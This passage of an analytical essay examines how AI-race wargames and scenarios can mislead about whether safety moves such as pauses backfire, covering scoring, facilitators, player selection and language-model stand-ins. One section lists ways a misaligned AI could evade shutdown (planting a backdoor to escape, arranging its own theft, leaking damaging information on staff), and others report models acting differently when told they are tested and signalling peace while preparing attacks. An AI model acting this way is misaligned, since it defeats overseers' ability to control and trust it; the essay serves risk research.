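Whether the leader's pause reduces risk depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the pause lowers risk by 10 points in the first future and raises it by 5 in the second. If those are the only possibilities, the pause reduces risk on average when the first is more than one-third likely. Before pausing, a company could learn a good deal about which future it is in by estimating how far behind its competitors are.

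The treaty does best when competitors are close together, because they then have the most to gain from stopping at the same time. This is also where the lone pause does worst. The treaty is vulnerable to a secret project, so the planners could spend more on intelligence gathering or shorten the halt, and then test the new version against the same three futures.

Publishing safety research is still useful in all three, but it doesn't make anyone stop, and it can speed up the race. In the AI Futures Project's scenario with close competitors, Elaris uses NeuroMorph's research to train a faster kind of model without the misbehaviour it had seen before. This makes the model safer and immediately speeds up Elaris's work on more powerful ones.

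A table like this covers only the futures someone put in it. Adding a column in which the AI resists a shutdown, for example, would make the leader's pause look more dangerous even with a nine-month lead.

### A warning that some readers took as a reason to race

A frightening scenario, once published, is a public warning, and readers may react to it in ways its authors did not want. One critic complained that many people took *AI 2027* as a warning about losing to China, because the arms race drives most of its plot. The critic also noted that only American AI is ever aligned in the story, so an American victory and a safe outcome seem to be the same thing.

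The critic's main evidence was an interview in which the US vice president, JD Vance, said he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would keep going and dominate America with its AI. Another reader found this answer encouraging because Vance had treated a pause as a real possibility. American officials had worried about technological competition with China for more than a decade, so Vance might have given the same answer without reading *AI 2027*.

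The authors say they aimed to predict accurately and hope the events they describe do not happen. They also say they disagree with many of the choices in both endings but consider slowing down better than racing. *AI 2040* centres on cooperation with China, though Semafor reports that people who reject the idea that superintelligence would destroy humanity have criticised it. To find out whether either scenario makes officials more willing to race, someone would have to ask them about a pause before and after they read it, and compare their answers with those of officials who read something else.

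## How rules, facilitators and sponsors can decide the result

Readers of a written scenario can see when its author changes a premise, but the organisers of a game build many of their premises into the scoring and timetable, and players act on them without discussing them. Some scoring and timetable choices push players towards a hostile reaction to a safety move, while others leave them no way to react.

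### What a pause is worth to each player

Scoring affects the result most directly. Suppose two players each decide whether to pause AI development or race ahead. Each gets 3 points if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one pauses, that player gets 0, and the organisers still have to choose how many points the other gets for racing. The table shows one player's points.

| One player's choice | The other player pauses | The other player races |
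|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if racing alone pays 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if racing alone pays 2 | 2 | 1 |

If racing alone earns 4 points, racing is always better, because it earns 4 instead of 3 when the other player pauses and 1 instead of 0 when the other player races. Both players race and get 1 point each, though they would have got 3 each if both had paused. If racing alone earns 2, pausing is the best reply to a pause, but racing is still the best reply to racing, so the choice now depends on trust. If *q* is the chance that the other player pauses, pausing earns 3*q* on average and racing earns 1 + *q*, so pausing is better when *q* is above 50%. The same two people may therefore race in one game and cooperate in the other.

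Intelligence Rising is closer to the first version. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the game is implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain is another's loss. Zero-sum scoring makes pauses fail more often, but a failed pause hasn't backfired if the rival would have raced anyway. The scoring mainly hides cases in which one side's pause persuades the other to pause too.

Winner-takes-all scoring can also create a real backfire if a trailing team had nearly given up. In an invented example, winning is worth 10 points, racing all-out loses a team 2 points, and a trailing team that races has a 10% chance of winning if the leader carries on. Racing would lose it a point on average, so it doesn't try. If the leader pauses and the chance rises to 50%, racing gains it 3 points on average, so the pause starts a race. But if the rules also gave each team 4 points for pausing together,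 the trailing team would do better to join the pause.

Real governments do care about coming out ahead, so a game that rewarded only cooperation would also be misleading. Knowing which way the scoring biases players still helps in interpreting the results. When Intelligence Rising players kept a pause, they did so even though the scoring discouraged it, so their restraint is more informative than the racing in other games, which the rules encouraged.

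### Speed, dominance and cheating

The designers of Intelligence Rising deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than in their own median estimates. A faster pace gives players fewer turns to build trust or set up inspections, so agreements look more fragile. It also hides slow reactions. If a country cut off from advanced chips needs six years to build its own factories, a game in which AGI arrives after four years won't show the country completing them.

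Designers also choose whether the first team to build AGI stays ahead for good. In Intelligence Rising, a team that builds it safely wins, so the game assumes lasting dominance and can't test it. This rule makes runners-up more likely to attack a leader or exploit a pause. Suppose a rival loses 10 points for each year it is behind the leader. If it attacks, it loses 50 points but has a 50% chance of preventing all the losses from being behind. The attack is worth attempting only if the lead would otherwise last more than ten years, and a game that ends with the first AGI effectively makes players assume it will. RAND avoided this bias in Two Moonshots by leaving the question to its participants.

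The rules on cheating can decide whether a treaty holds. In the version of the two-player game where racing alone scores 4 points, a player who cheats gains 1 point while the other side keeps its word. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than 1. The penalty therefore has to exceed 2 points if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and 10 points if they catch one in ten. Organisers who make research easy to hide and punish it lightly will see treaties collapse. By contrast, the lack of false alarms in Intelligence Rising makes treaties look sturdier than they are.

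### Missing actors and the last turn

A game that leaves out an actor also leaves out its reactions, and which way this biases the result depends on who is missing. If nobody plays the companies in countries with looser rules, a ban looks safer than it is. Treaties look weaker than they are when the game has no courts, employees or journalists who could resist a government that breaks one.

A fixed ending also encourages defection. On the last turn of the game where racing alone scores 4, a player who breaks the pause gains a point and nobody has time to respond. Both players can foresee this, so they have no future cooperation to protect on the turn before, and the same reasoning can undo the agreement on each earlier turn. This may explain why some hurried treaties collapsed in the closing minutes of Intelligence Rising.

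Organisers can avoid the problem by ending the game at random. Suppose that they roll a die after each turn and continue only on a 3 or higher, and that any breach ends cooperation for good. Keeping the pause is then worth 9 points on average, compared with 6 for breaking it. A random ending is also often more realistic, because governments rarely know which decision will be their last. An exception is a government that thinks AGI is a few weeks away and expects the winner to dominate.

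A game that stops early can also hide harm. If a treaty holds until the session ends but would have caused a war two turns later, the organisers will record a success.

### The adjudicator as a player

*Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, from CSIAC, a US Defense Department information centre, describes two extreme ways to decide what happens in a wargame. Under *rigid adjudication*, the results of the game system apply in every situation, and the game may not need a referee. Under *free adjudication*, referees decide using their own expertise. A mistaken rigid rule produces the same error in every game, which can make the error look like a reliable finding. With free adjudication, errors vary with the referee and are harder to trace.

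In *Adjudication* (2011), Stephen Downes-Martin, a professor at the US Naval War College, argued that free adjudication breaks down when the problem is new. Adjudicators can use physics and a long record of past fighting to decide what happens when small units meet. There is no comparable record for an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, or for an AI race. The adjudicators have to decide "how the world works" during the game, although they know no more about it than the players do. They also control what each team learns, so Downes-Martin concluded that they are the dominant players. Putting more senior experts on the panel may not solve this, because research he cites suggests that experienced people tend to be overconfident in situations that are new to them.

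The facilitators of Intelligence Rising had the same power, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that the same people designed the game and wrote the study. If they expected a treaty without inspections to fail, that expectation could have affected the rules, the rulings and their memory of the result. But the facilitators changed their view of a Chinese victory, which suggests that the players were not simply acting out what the facilitators already believed.

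Downes-Martin's main remedy is to analyse adjudicators as players, recording what they decided and why. He would also pay less attention to players' decisions and more to their beliefs, because people are bad at predicting what they would do with different information, while their beliefs tend to survive contradictory evidence. Each team would write down the message it meant to send with an action, and its opponent would write down the message it received. The Naval War College collected this kind of information in a nuclear wargame in 2009.

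The method would suit AI games well. Suppose the American team pauses and writes that it wants to open talks, while the Chinese team writes that the Americans must be hiding a breakthrough. If the Chinese team then races, the notes show that a misunderstanding was involved, and the American team could try a pause that is easier to verify.

Downes-Martin only hypothesized that beliefs carry over to the real world better than decisions do. Forecasting research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong is a reason to keep studying decisions too.

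### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-documented dispute over adjudication concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, an American military exercise. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, it was the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted, with more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations. It combined live forces with computer simulations to assess "rapid decisive operations", the command's new concept for fighting wars. The American side, called Blue, faced Red, the forces of a general who controlled the south of a fictional Gulf state. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played Red's commander.

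Van Riper attacked first, with ships, aircraft and missiles. A retired naval officer who examined the results judged that Blue had lost several major warships and four amphibious ships. The controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper described the dispute in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a secret report that the Pentagon declassified in 2024. He wrote that the controllers had "re-engineered" the losses, starting from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue.

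The controllers also repeatedly changed the rules for night operations. By 29 July, only Blue could start a land battle at night. From that day, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders to Red's staff. Red's air defences had to switch on their radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. When Blue could not gather enough force to take four disputed islands, the controllers had Red's troops on two of them surrender. The director also barred Van Riper from using chemical weapons, saying this did not fit the character he was playing.

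Van Riper was not a neutral witness, but his report includes points that count against his case. He rated several of the restrictions as having only a minor effect on the assessment. He also recorded a software flaw that helped Red by preventing Blue's ships from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. Without the hits from those missiles, Blue would have lost one fewer ship.

The controllers made some of their decisions for practical reasons, because they lacked staff for the night shift and had to keep the simulation in step with live events. Restoring the sunken ships was reasonable, since thousands of people would otherwise have had little left to practise, provided that the analysis still counted the original losses. In War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, Gary Anderson, who served on the red team, and Dave Dilegge write that the controllers promised to count those losses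 but did not. The command's deputy commander then announced that the exercise had validated the concepts. Anderson and Dilegge advise that people who developed a concept should never run the game that tests it or analyse the results.

Red's first strike also shows how an exercise's design can produce what looks like backfire. Blue had sent Red a declaration with eight demands and a deadline of 27 July. Van Riper wrote that his character saw no option but to strike first after twice failing to open talks. He also noted that the exercise could not have allowed negotiations to succeed, because the forces were there to fight. An analyst who overlooked this constraint could conclude that the ultimatum had provoked the attack, though the same ultimatum might have led to a settlement if Red had been able to negotiate.

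Organisers of AI games face similar choices on a smaller scale. If a team wrecks a treaty in the first hour, the facilitator may want to restore it so that the players can use the remaining time. That does no harm if the organisers record the collapse in the after-action report and explain that later events depended on the facilitator's intervention.

### Pressure from above, and the wish to teach

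The people who change a game are often more senior than the person running it. In *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (2014), Downes-Martin warned game directors about pressure from their superiors, senior players and sponsors. He had watched a senior officer and a sponsor's representative force changes halfway through a major game, over the director's objections. Afterwards, analysts could not match information from before and after the changes. In another game, a retired three-star officer who led a team redesigned the exercise during play, and the director lacked the skill and courage to stop him.

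Downes-Martin compared these conditions with three risk factors that appear in nearly all cases of scientific fraud. The researchers think they already know the answer, their careers are under pressure, and nobody expects another experiment to reproduce the result exactly. All three can be present in an AI game without anyone acting dishonestly. For example, an official who has promised a minister that a chip ban will work has a reason to dislike a game in which the ban starts a war.

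Downes-Martin advised directors to interview the sponsor in person about what they want from the game and why, and to get senior players to accept the design in advance. A sponsor's staff once told him their chief's top priority, but when he insisted on meeting the chief, the chief flatly contradicted them. If superiors order a change during play, the director should record who asked for it and how it affected the results. He also preferred funding that the sponsor does not control.

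RAND's AI exercises come fairly close to that arrangement. Smith and colleagues report that the centre started the research on its own initiative and funded it from RAND's operating income and gifts. The donors include Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Founders Pledge, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and CSER. RAND states that its donors and grantors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations", and nothing in the report contradicts this. Two RAND colleagues reviewed the work.

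That assurance covers the findings, but donors can still affect which questions researchers can afford to ask. Several of these donors support work on catastrophic risks from AI. If they fund exercises about runaway AI agents more readily than exercises about a needless ban, the published exercises will contain more situations in which safety moves are useful, which would make backfire look rarer than it is. A defence ministry that funded games about hostile rivals could create the opposite bias, since almost any restraint looks dangerous when the scenario begins with an enemy about to attack.

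Many organisers also want to teach or persuade. CSER describes Intelligence Rising as a way for decision-makers to stress-test their assumptions and get a stronger sense of how AI might develop. The team has made five versions for different audiences, including an educational board game. A teacher with one afternoon may let a weak treaty collapse so that players learn to ask for inspections. That could be a good lesson, but the number of collapsed treaties would then partly reflect what the teacher wanted to teach.

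In a 2013 journal article, Downes-Martin limited his argument about adjudication to games that explore unfamiliar situations, not games that teach officers about well-understood ones. That exception hardly applies to AI games, because nobody understands a race to build AGI well enough to know the right lessons. Even a teaching game passes on its designers' guesses.

Organisers who want to persuade people have a further reason to prefer dramatic endings. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* proposes a large role-playing event to build up the field of AI safety. If the aim is to bring in newcomers, a game in which the world ends because one company cheated will probably work better than one with ten years of successful inspections. Organisers who want to win support for a treaty may instead avoid testing it hard.

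### Publishing the rules and letting others run them

Biased design is a weaker objection to games than it may seem. An adviser who tells a minister that China would exploit a pause also makes assumptions about speed, dominance and cheating, and may never write them down. A game's organisers can publish theirs, and anyone who disagrees can change an assumption and play again. *AGI Animals Wargame*, which tested strategies for animal advocacy in a world approaching AGI, released its materials and instructions so that other groups could run the game.

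The seven design choices discussed here, from who may win to who decides outcomes, give 2⁷ = 128 versions even if each has only two settings, which is too many to test. Organisers could instead start from a standard version and change one choice at a time, which requires only eight versions. Playing each five times would take 40 games, slightly fewer than the Intelligence Rising facilitators ran in four years. Organisers who can't run that many could begin with the scoring, because it can reverse a player's best response to a pause. If players still exploited the pause when they could all win together, the scoring could not fully explain why they did so.

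A second facilitator could also rule on the same actions without seeing the first one's decisions. If one put the chance that a chip ban leads to an invasion at 30% and the other put it at 5%, readers would know that the war in the game depended heavily on who was facilitating. This would take little extra time, because the players would not have to return.

Software makes repetition easier still. Contrary Research runs a game in which five teams compete in the global AI race and an AI game master decides what happens, without dice. It tells players that results depend on the quality of their strategy and negotiation, although the game master judges that quality. Organisers could run the same moves through such a program a hundred times, or tell it to assume a more cautious Chinese government. But a hundred rulings from one model would share that model's assumptions, so agreement among them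 would be weaker evidence than agreement among a few people with different views.

Outsiders who run a game also need a record of past rulings, because they have to know how its organisers filled the gaps in the rules. Facilitators from the organisers' own small circle of AI safety researchers might make the same rulings for the same reasons, so a facilitator who expects treaties to hold would test the original results harder.

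## How the choice of players changes the result

Organisers often recruit players from the same small circle as their facilitators. The groups that played Intelligence Rising were mostly European or North American and already interested in AI. All five conference games took place at effective altruism events, and many members of that movement regard AI as a serious threat to humanity. Such players need little persuading that a race to build AI could be dangerous, and they may value a pause more than a trade minister or a company's head of sales would.

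Small differences of this kind compound when several parties have to cooperate. In an invented example, each of four teams has a 90% chance of keeping a treaty because its players worry about AI, so all four keep it in about 66% of games. If the real governments and companies would each have a 70% chance, the treaty would survive only about 24% of the time. The choice of players could also make cooperation look less likely than it is, because people who have read a lot about AI races may expect their rivals to cheat, and so cheat first. Organisers could learn the direction of the bias by asking players beforehand how they expect the others to behave, and by repeating the game with people who think the danger is exaggerated.

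### Experts, officials and experienced players

A crisis game about Taiwan shows how much a team's disposition can matter. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams to advise the US president in a simulated standoff between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats. In the second of two moves, an AI-enabled American weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, whatever the teams had recommended in the first.

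Teams that had chosen aggressive actions in the first move did so again 94% of the time, while teams that had chosen de-escalatory actions turned aggressive 65% of the time. The teams' earlier choices had not changed the situation, so much of the gap probably comes from differences between the players, though some teams may have wanted to look consistent. An organiser who happened to invite only the more hawkish teams would have reported a higher risk of escalation.

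The organisers also varied the weapon's accuracy, its crew's training and China's attitude, but only China's attitude made a detectable difference to the experts' choices. If players in AI games behave similarly, their reaction to a pause will depend more on what they think the rival intends than on technical details, so knowledge of the rival should be valuable.

Skill at playing games seems to matter less. *The best laid plans or lack thereof* (2021) compares how groups with different expertise make decisions in a tabletop game about security. The researchers had run the game with thousands of people, including professional board game developers, and found that the developers had little or no advantage. This finding may not apply to exercises about an AI pause, because the tabletop game has a score and nobody can score a reaction to a pause as right or wrong.

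There is little evidence that officials would react differently from other informed people. In Green, Graefe and Armstrong's research, experts who guessed alone did as badly as novices, and RAND's Robot Insurgency groups agreed about China whether or not they included many officials. Students may therefore be good enough for discovering possible reactions. Organisers would have to give students and officials the same briefing and options to find out how often officials would choose each reaction.

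### Western players as China

One finding from the 43 games of Intelligence Rising is that China acts responsibly. But the players, who were mostly Western, were less at ease portraying China than the other actors. A player who doesn't know how the Chinese leadership would weigh a treaty has to guess, and the easiest way is to ask what a sensible government would do. If the player already thinks AI is dangerous, the Chinese government they portray will think so too. Some players may also hold back to avoid making China a villain.

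The finding may still be right about the real China, but these games add little evidence for it. They could miss a backfire if Chinese leaders would exploit a pause that a worried European playing China would respect. The facilitators' view of a Chinese victory may also have softened partly because they watched Western players behave well in the role. Retired American officers might have played a much more hostile China, but their play would not have been better evidence about the real one.

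American players also struggled to switch from one president to the next when an election in the game brought the other party to power. A player who dislikes the new president's party may keep the old policy out of habit, which makes a treaty look durable, or may tear up the treaty to show that something has changed. Organisers could bring in different players for the new administration to avoid relying on one person's acting. These players would also have to learn what their predecessors had promised, as real officials do.

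### Moves nobody at the table thinks of

Even well-chosen players leave out moves that the real actors might make. Hundreds of people had played in the AI Futures Project's games, yet a reader of *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending asked why Agent-4 had not prepared for a shutdown, and suggested three precautions:

- It could plant a backdoor in the company's network so that it could escape after a shutdown.
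- It could let a competitor steal a copy of it in a way that looked like an ordinary security failure.
- It could leak damaging information about the employees who wanted to slow down.

Kokotajlo replied that none of this had happened in his team's games, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. He thought the strategies were plausible but doubted that all of them were low-risk. He also said that political manipulation was close to what the race ending already showed.

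Each omission makes the shutdown look safer than it might be, because a misaligned system running as thousands of copies could spend months preparing. The group's 2026 scenario about competing AIs does include a deliberate theft. Publishing a scenario can thus reveal moves that many sessions have missed, because readers have more time than players and think differently.

Language models can also suggest moves. George Mason University's National Security Institute tested this in December 2023 with a game about a crippled American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes how two versions of a senior White House committee handled the crisis, one made up of people and the other played entirely by GPT-4. GPT-4 proposed plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid, a public communications strategy and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which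 the human committee had considered. The human members said afterwards that they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if an adviser had raised them. When players overlook moves like these, a game can make a crisis look worse than it need be.

The CIA and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies, gave human players AI assistants in an April 2025 game. It ran on Snow Globe, In-Q-Tel's software for games in which players can attempt anything. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan et al., 2025) reports that three-quarters of the participants who answered a survey said their assistant had suggested an action they had not considered. Only six people took part, so the figure probably represents three of four respondents. Everyone had an assistant, so there was no control group, unlike in the test of GPT-4's proposals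 in the destroyer game.

The choice of model affects which suggestions players hear. In earlier tests of Snow Globe, the small model Mistral 7B often turned to diplomatic negotiation even when the organisers had told it to play someone with a different temperament. A larger model did this less often. An organiser who asked Mistral 7B how a rival might respond to a pause could have received a list of talks and summits that left out hostile reactions.

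### When caution invited an attack

The George Mason game also shows how a model's style of play can change what an opponent does. The human committee threatened force, launched cyber operations, imposed broad sanctions and escorted ships through the strait. GPT-4 mostly played defensively and used high-level diplomacy to reduce tension. Institute staff played China separately against each committee. They backed down against the humans, but against GPT-4 they attacked Kinmen and Matsu, two island groups held by Taiwan, to prepare for an invasion.

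Jaffer and Jones think the staff attacked partly because GPT-4 had signalled that it wanted to avoid confrontation. If so, its restraint backfired. But the game ran only once, and Americans were again playing China, so they may have attributed their own ideas about resolve and weakness to China. The staff were also not fully separated from the human committee and joined some conversations during its meetings, so they may have backed down against the committee because they knew more about its members. GPT-4 sometimes left questions unanswered, and its operators chose not to ask again, so part of what looked like caution could have been an incomplete answer.

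### Three early models against the experts

Lamparth and colleagues made a much more controlled comparison. They gave the Taiwan crisis to three older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with the same instructions and options as the teams of human experts. Each model simulated ten teams in each of eight versions of the scenario, for a total of 80 games. The teams could choose from 21 actions over the two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

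Counting matching actions can hide an important difference, because it gives a disagreement about opening fire the same weight as a far less important one about domestic intelligence. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to fire on the Chinese vessels. It was even more likely to fire when the briefing included the president's priorities, although one of those was to avoid escalation. All three models were more likely than the humans to choose holding fire unless fired upon.

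How aggressive a player appears also depends on how actions are scored. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) gives each de-escalatory action −2 points, a non-violent escalation 12, a violent one 28 and a nuclear one 60. Lamparth and colleagues subtract the number of de-escalatory actions from the number of aggressive ones. A player who launches one violent attack and makes two peace offers scores 24 on the weighted scale, suggesting escalation, but −1 on the simple count, suggesting restraint.

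The models were better at choosing actions similar to those of the human players than at imitating the players themselves. Their simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Instructing them to argue did not help. The models' choices also did not change significantly when the researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath. A government's hawks and doves may disagree bitterly over how to answer a rival's pause, and a simulation with these models would have left out both the disagreement and the chance that the hawks would prevail.

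### An AI plays Russia

In November 2025, the George Mason institute reversed the arrangement and used an AI as the adversary. Fifteen officers from 12 NATO countries played against ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model, which took the part of Russia (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform under naval escort anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

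When Norway tried to board and inspect the platform, the AI sent armed coastguard ships to block it. The AI also protested to the UN, stopped exports of Arctic oil, staged footage that portrayed the boarding as aggression, and ordered covert underwater operations. Few human players would put together such a detailed response in one turn. The officers disagreed about whether to continue. Inspectors enforcing an AI treaty could provoke a similar mix of legal, economic and military resistance.

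However, participants also noticed that the AI seemed to keep up the pressure whatever NATO did. Its instructions adjusted the influence of different Russian ministries after each NATO action, but only in steps of 0.1, which made little difference to its behaviour. This is a serious flaw in a search for backfire, because an opponent that acts the same way whatever the players do can make a game tense and realistic without showing how a rival might react to their strategy.

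The officers and four outside specialists on Russia found the AI's behaviour coherent but too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or lashed out after a humiliation. The organisers had partly caused this, because the prompt penalised escalation and didn't describe Vladimir Putin's personality. The specialists added that Russian leaders often see hostility in well-meant Western actions. A simulated Russia without that suspicion would make a safety move look less likely to backfire than it is.

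The AI also made factual mistakes. It cited a maritime treaty to justify a "safety zone" around the platform, until the Latvian attaché pointed out that the treaty doesn't provide for one. It also offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied gas, which Poland doesn't buy. The specialists could judge whether the AI's behaviour was plausible, but nobody could check it against what Russia would have done.

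### Newer models in simulated crises

Research from 2026 found that more capable models still differ from people and from one another. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with graduate students in four simulations, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. Each group of students represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. The models received the same reading and options.

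| Model | Choices matching the students, round 1 | Choices matching the students, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time. Four models did clearly better than that in the first round, but none did in the second. Agreement fell partly because the wildfire exercise, where it was highest, had only one round. But the second round matters most for finding backfire, because that is when players respond to what others have done.

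The comparison did not include a second class of students. If another class had also matched the first only 30% of the time, the models would be no worse a substitute for the first class than other students. Solopova and colleagues did find that the models agreed with one another slightly more than with the students. The models' explanations also emphasised stability and cooperation and contained little reasoning about how to defeat an adversary.

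Models were not as mild in another set of simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models sometimes signalled peace while preparing to attack, and their threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence.

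Using Payne's models as the rivals in an exercise would make almost any safety move look dangerous. They never made a concession in any of the 21 games, whereas a real government might answer a pause with one. But the scenarios were all nuclear crises, some with a regime's survival at stake, and the same models might concede more in talks about inspecting data centres.

The models' behaviour also depended heavily on time limits. Claude won all its open-ended games but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 was comparatively passive in open-ended games and won none of them, but with a deadline it became willing to use nuclear weapons and won 75% of its games. An organiser who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games could have concluded that it was a safe stand-in for a cautious government. Most AI wargames contain something like a deadline, because players know that a rival is about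 to build AGI.

Adding a single sentence to the prompt can also have a large effect. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The description varied five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and each model rated all 32 versions ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the procedure with an extra sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values.

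Average willingness fell from about 21 points to 7, and it fell for all 20 models. One Google model's score dropped from 27 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 once it was added. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The evidence that they gave more weight to civilian victims was weak.

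An organiser might add such a sentence innocently, for example by explaining that the game is part of a study of AI safety. The simulated rivals could then become gentler, making a pause appear to provoke less hostility than it would without the sentence. Chupilkin's models made single decisions and had no opponent, so the size of the effect in a full game is unknown. Organisers can measure it by running their game with and without the sentence.

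### A thousand runs of one model

Language models are cheap and fast enough to make that kind of check routine. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024), which introduced the Snow Globe software, describes an exercise about an AI accident that takes a small group of people at least twenty minutes and Snow Globe under a minute. The software can play every role, decide what follows from the players' plans and add unexpected events.

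They also simulated a dispute between two invented countries over a province. They told each leader either to avoid war no matter what or to pursue the country's aims even if that meant starting a war, and ran each combination 20 times. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of the 20 runs with two peaceful leaders, 4 with one peaceful and one warlike leader, and 14 with two warlike leaders. Someone who played the mixed version once would most likely have seen peace and learned little about the danger.

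Here the leaders' characters mattered, unlike in the experiment with simulated pacifists and sociopaths. The instructions probably explain much of the difference, since they specified which goal came first and mentioned war explicitly. Hogan and Brennen warn against trusting the raw probabilities much. Comparing the versions is more useful. An organiser could write similar instructions for several possible Chinese governments, from one that fears AI to one that fears only the United States, and see which exploit a pause.

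Repeated runs also help reveal moves that a few runs would miss. If a model produces a certain reaction 2% of the time, the reaction has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100 runs, but only about a 10% chance in five. Repetition doesn't help if the model can't produce the reaction at all. If a model never makes concessions, a thousand runs will contain none, and their absence will look like strong evidence that real players wouldn't make them either.

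Repeated runs of one model share its blind spots, as an AI game master's rulings do, so they are not independent opponents. The random variation between runs is closer to one person's changes of mood than to the differences between governments. With a correlation of only 0.1 between runs, a thousand runs would provide about as much information as ten independent opponents. More runs of GPT-5.2 in Payne's open-ended games would have measured its passivity more precisely without indicating how it behaved under a deadline.

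Using models from several companies helps, but those models also share tendencies. All 20 of Chupilkin's models moved in the same direction after one sentence. He chose them for variety, so they do not represent all models, let alone all governments. Companies can also change a model without notice, so a game repeated six months later may have a different opponent under the same name. Organisers should record the exact version and instructions, and vary both. If one run in a thousand then produces a surprising reaction to a pause, they can ask people who know the government concerned whether its leaders might really react that way.

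## Testing whether the safety move caused the reaction

If a company pauses in a game and a rival then races ahead, the rival may have intended to race anyway. Overlooking this can make a helpful pause look harmful. Suppose a pause directly lowers risk by 10 points and a rival's racing adds 30. If the rival races in 60% of games with a pause, the net change appears to be −10 + (0.6 × 30) = +8 points, so the pause seems to backfire. But if the rival also races in 30% of games without a pause, the pause causes only the extra 30 percentage points of racing. The net change is then −10 + (0.3 × 30) = −1 point, a slight reduction in risk.

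### Two versions of one game

To find out how often the rival would have raced anyway, organisers can prepare two versions of the game that differ only in whether the company pauses, then assign each group of players to a version at random. If they ran the pause version with officials in spring and the other with students in autumn, any difference in results could come from the players or from that season's news. The AI Futures Project's two games about a pause, which Washington proposed in one and Beijing in the other, differed in several such ways.

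The organisers should also decide before play what counts as racing. Otherwise they can look through a dozen measures afterwards and report the one that happened to differ. The people who classify the players' actions should not know which version they are looking at, because someone who knows the leader has paused may see a rival's routine hiring as an attempt to overtake.

*Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) argues that games let political scientists study rare events and decisions that are hard to observe. *Article Review 157* (Tecott, 2022) summarises their reasons for expecting players to behave more like real decision-makers than survey respondents do: games are more immersive, the players can be experts, they interact with one another, and they face the consequences of their choices. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues still recommend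 using games to explain why something happened, not to predict what will happen.

Tecott thinks this understates what the method can do. Learning what causes a behaviour should also improve estimates of how likely it is, and repeating a well-designed experiment many times should shift those estimates. But Tecott doubts that players behave as leaders would if millions of lives were really at stake.

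Comparing two versions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If players are too aggressive by the same amount in both versions, the excess cancels out when the organisers subtract one rate of racing from the other. It doesn't cancel out if players are so aggressive that they nearly always race, because the pause then can't raise that rate much further.

### SIGNAL, a nuclear game played 425 times

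A large experiment on nuclear weapons shows how misleading a game can be without a comparison. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) tested whether smaller, more specialised nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. It used SIGNAL, an online game in which three invented countries, two of them with nuclear weapons, compete for territory and resources over five rounds. In 209 games the nuclear countries had only large weapons, and in 216 they also had low-yield weapons and weapons designed to disable infrastructure. Software applied fixed rules, so no facilitator could influence the outcome.

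Players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of the games in both groups. Somebody who had watched only the 216 games with the new weapons could easily have blamed those weapons for the nuclear use. Even 425 games leave some doubt, since the results are compatible with a true change in the rate of nuclear use of roughly 8 or 9 percentage points in either direction.

The players also knew when the game would end, so they could attack in the last round without fear of retaliation. When Reddie and Goldblum left that round out, nuclear use was about 61% without the new weapons and 66% with them. The gap was not statistically significant, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than 5% of the time.

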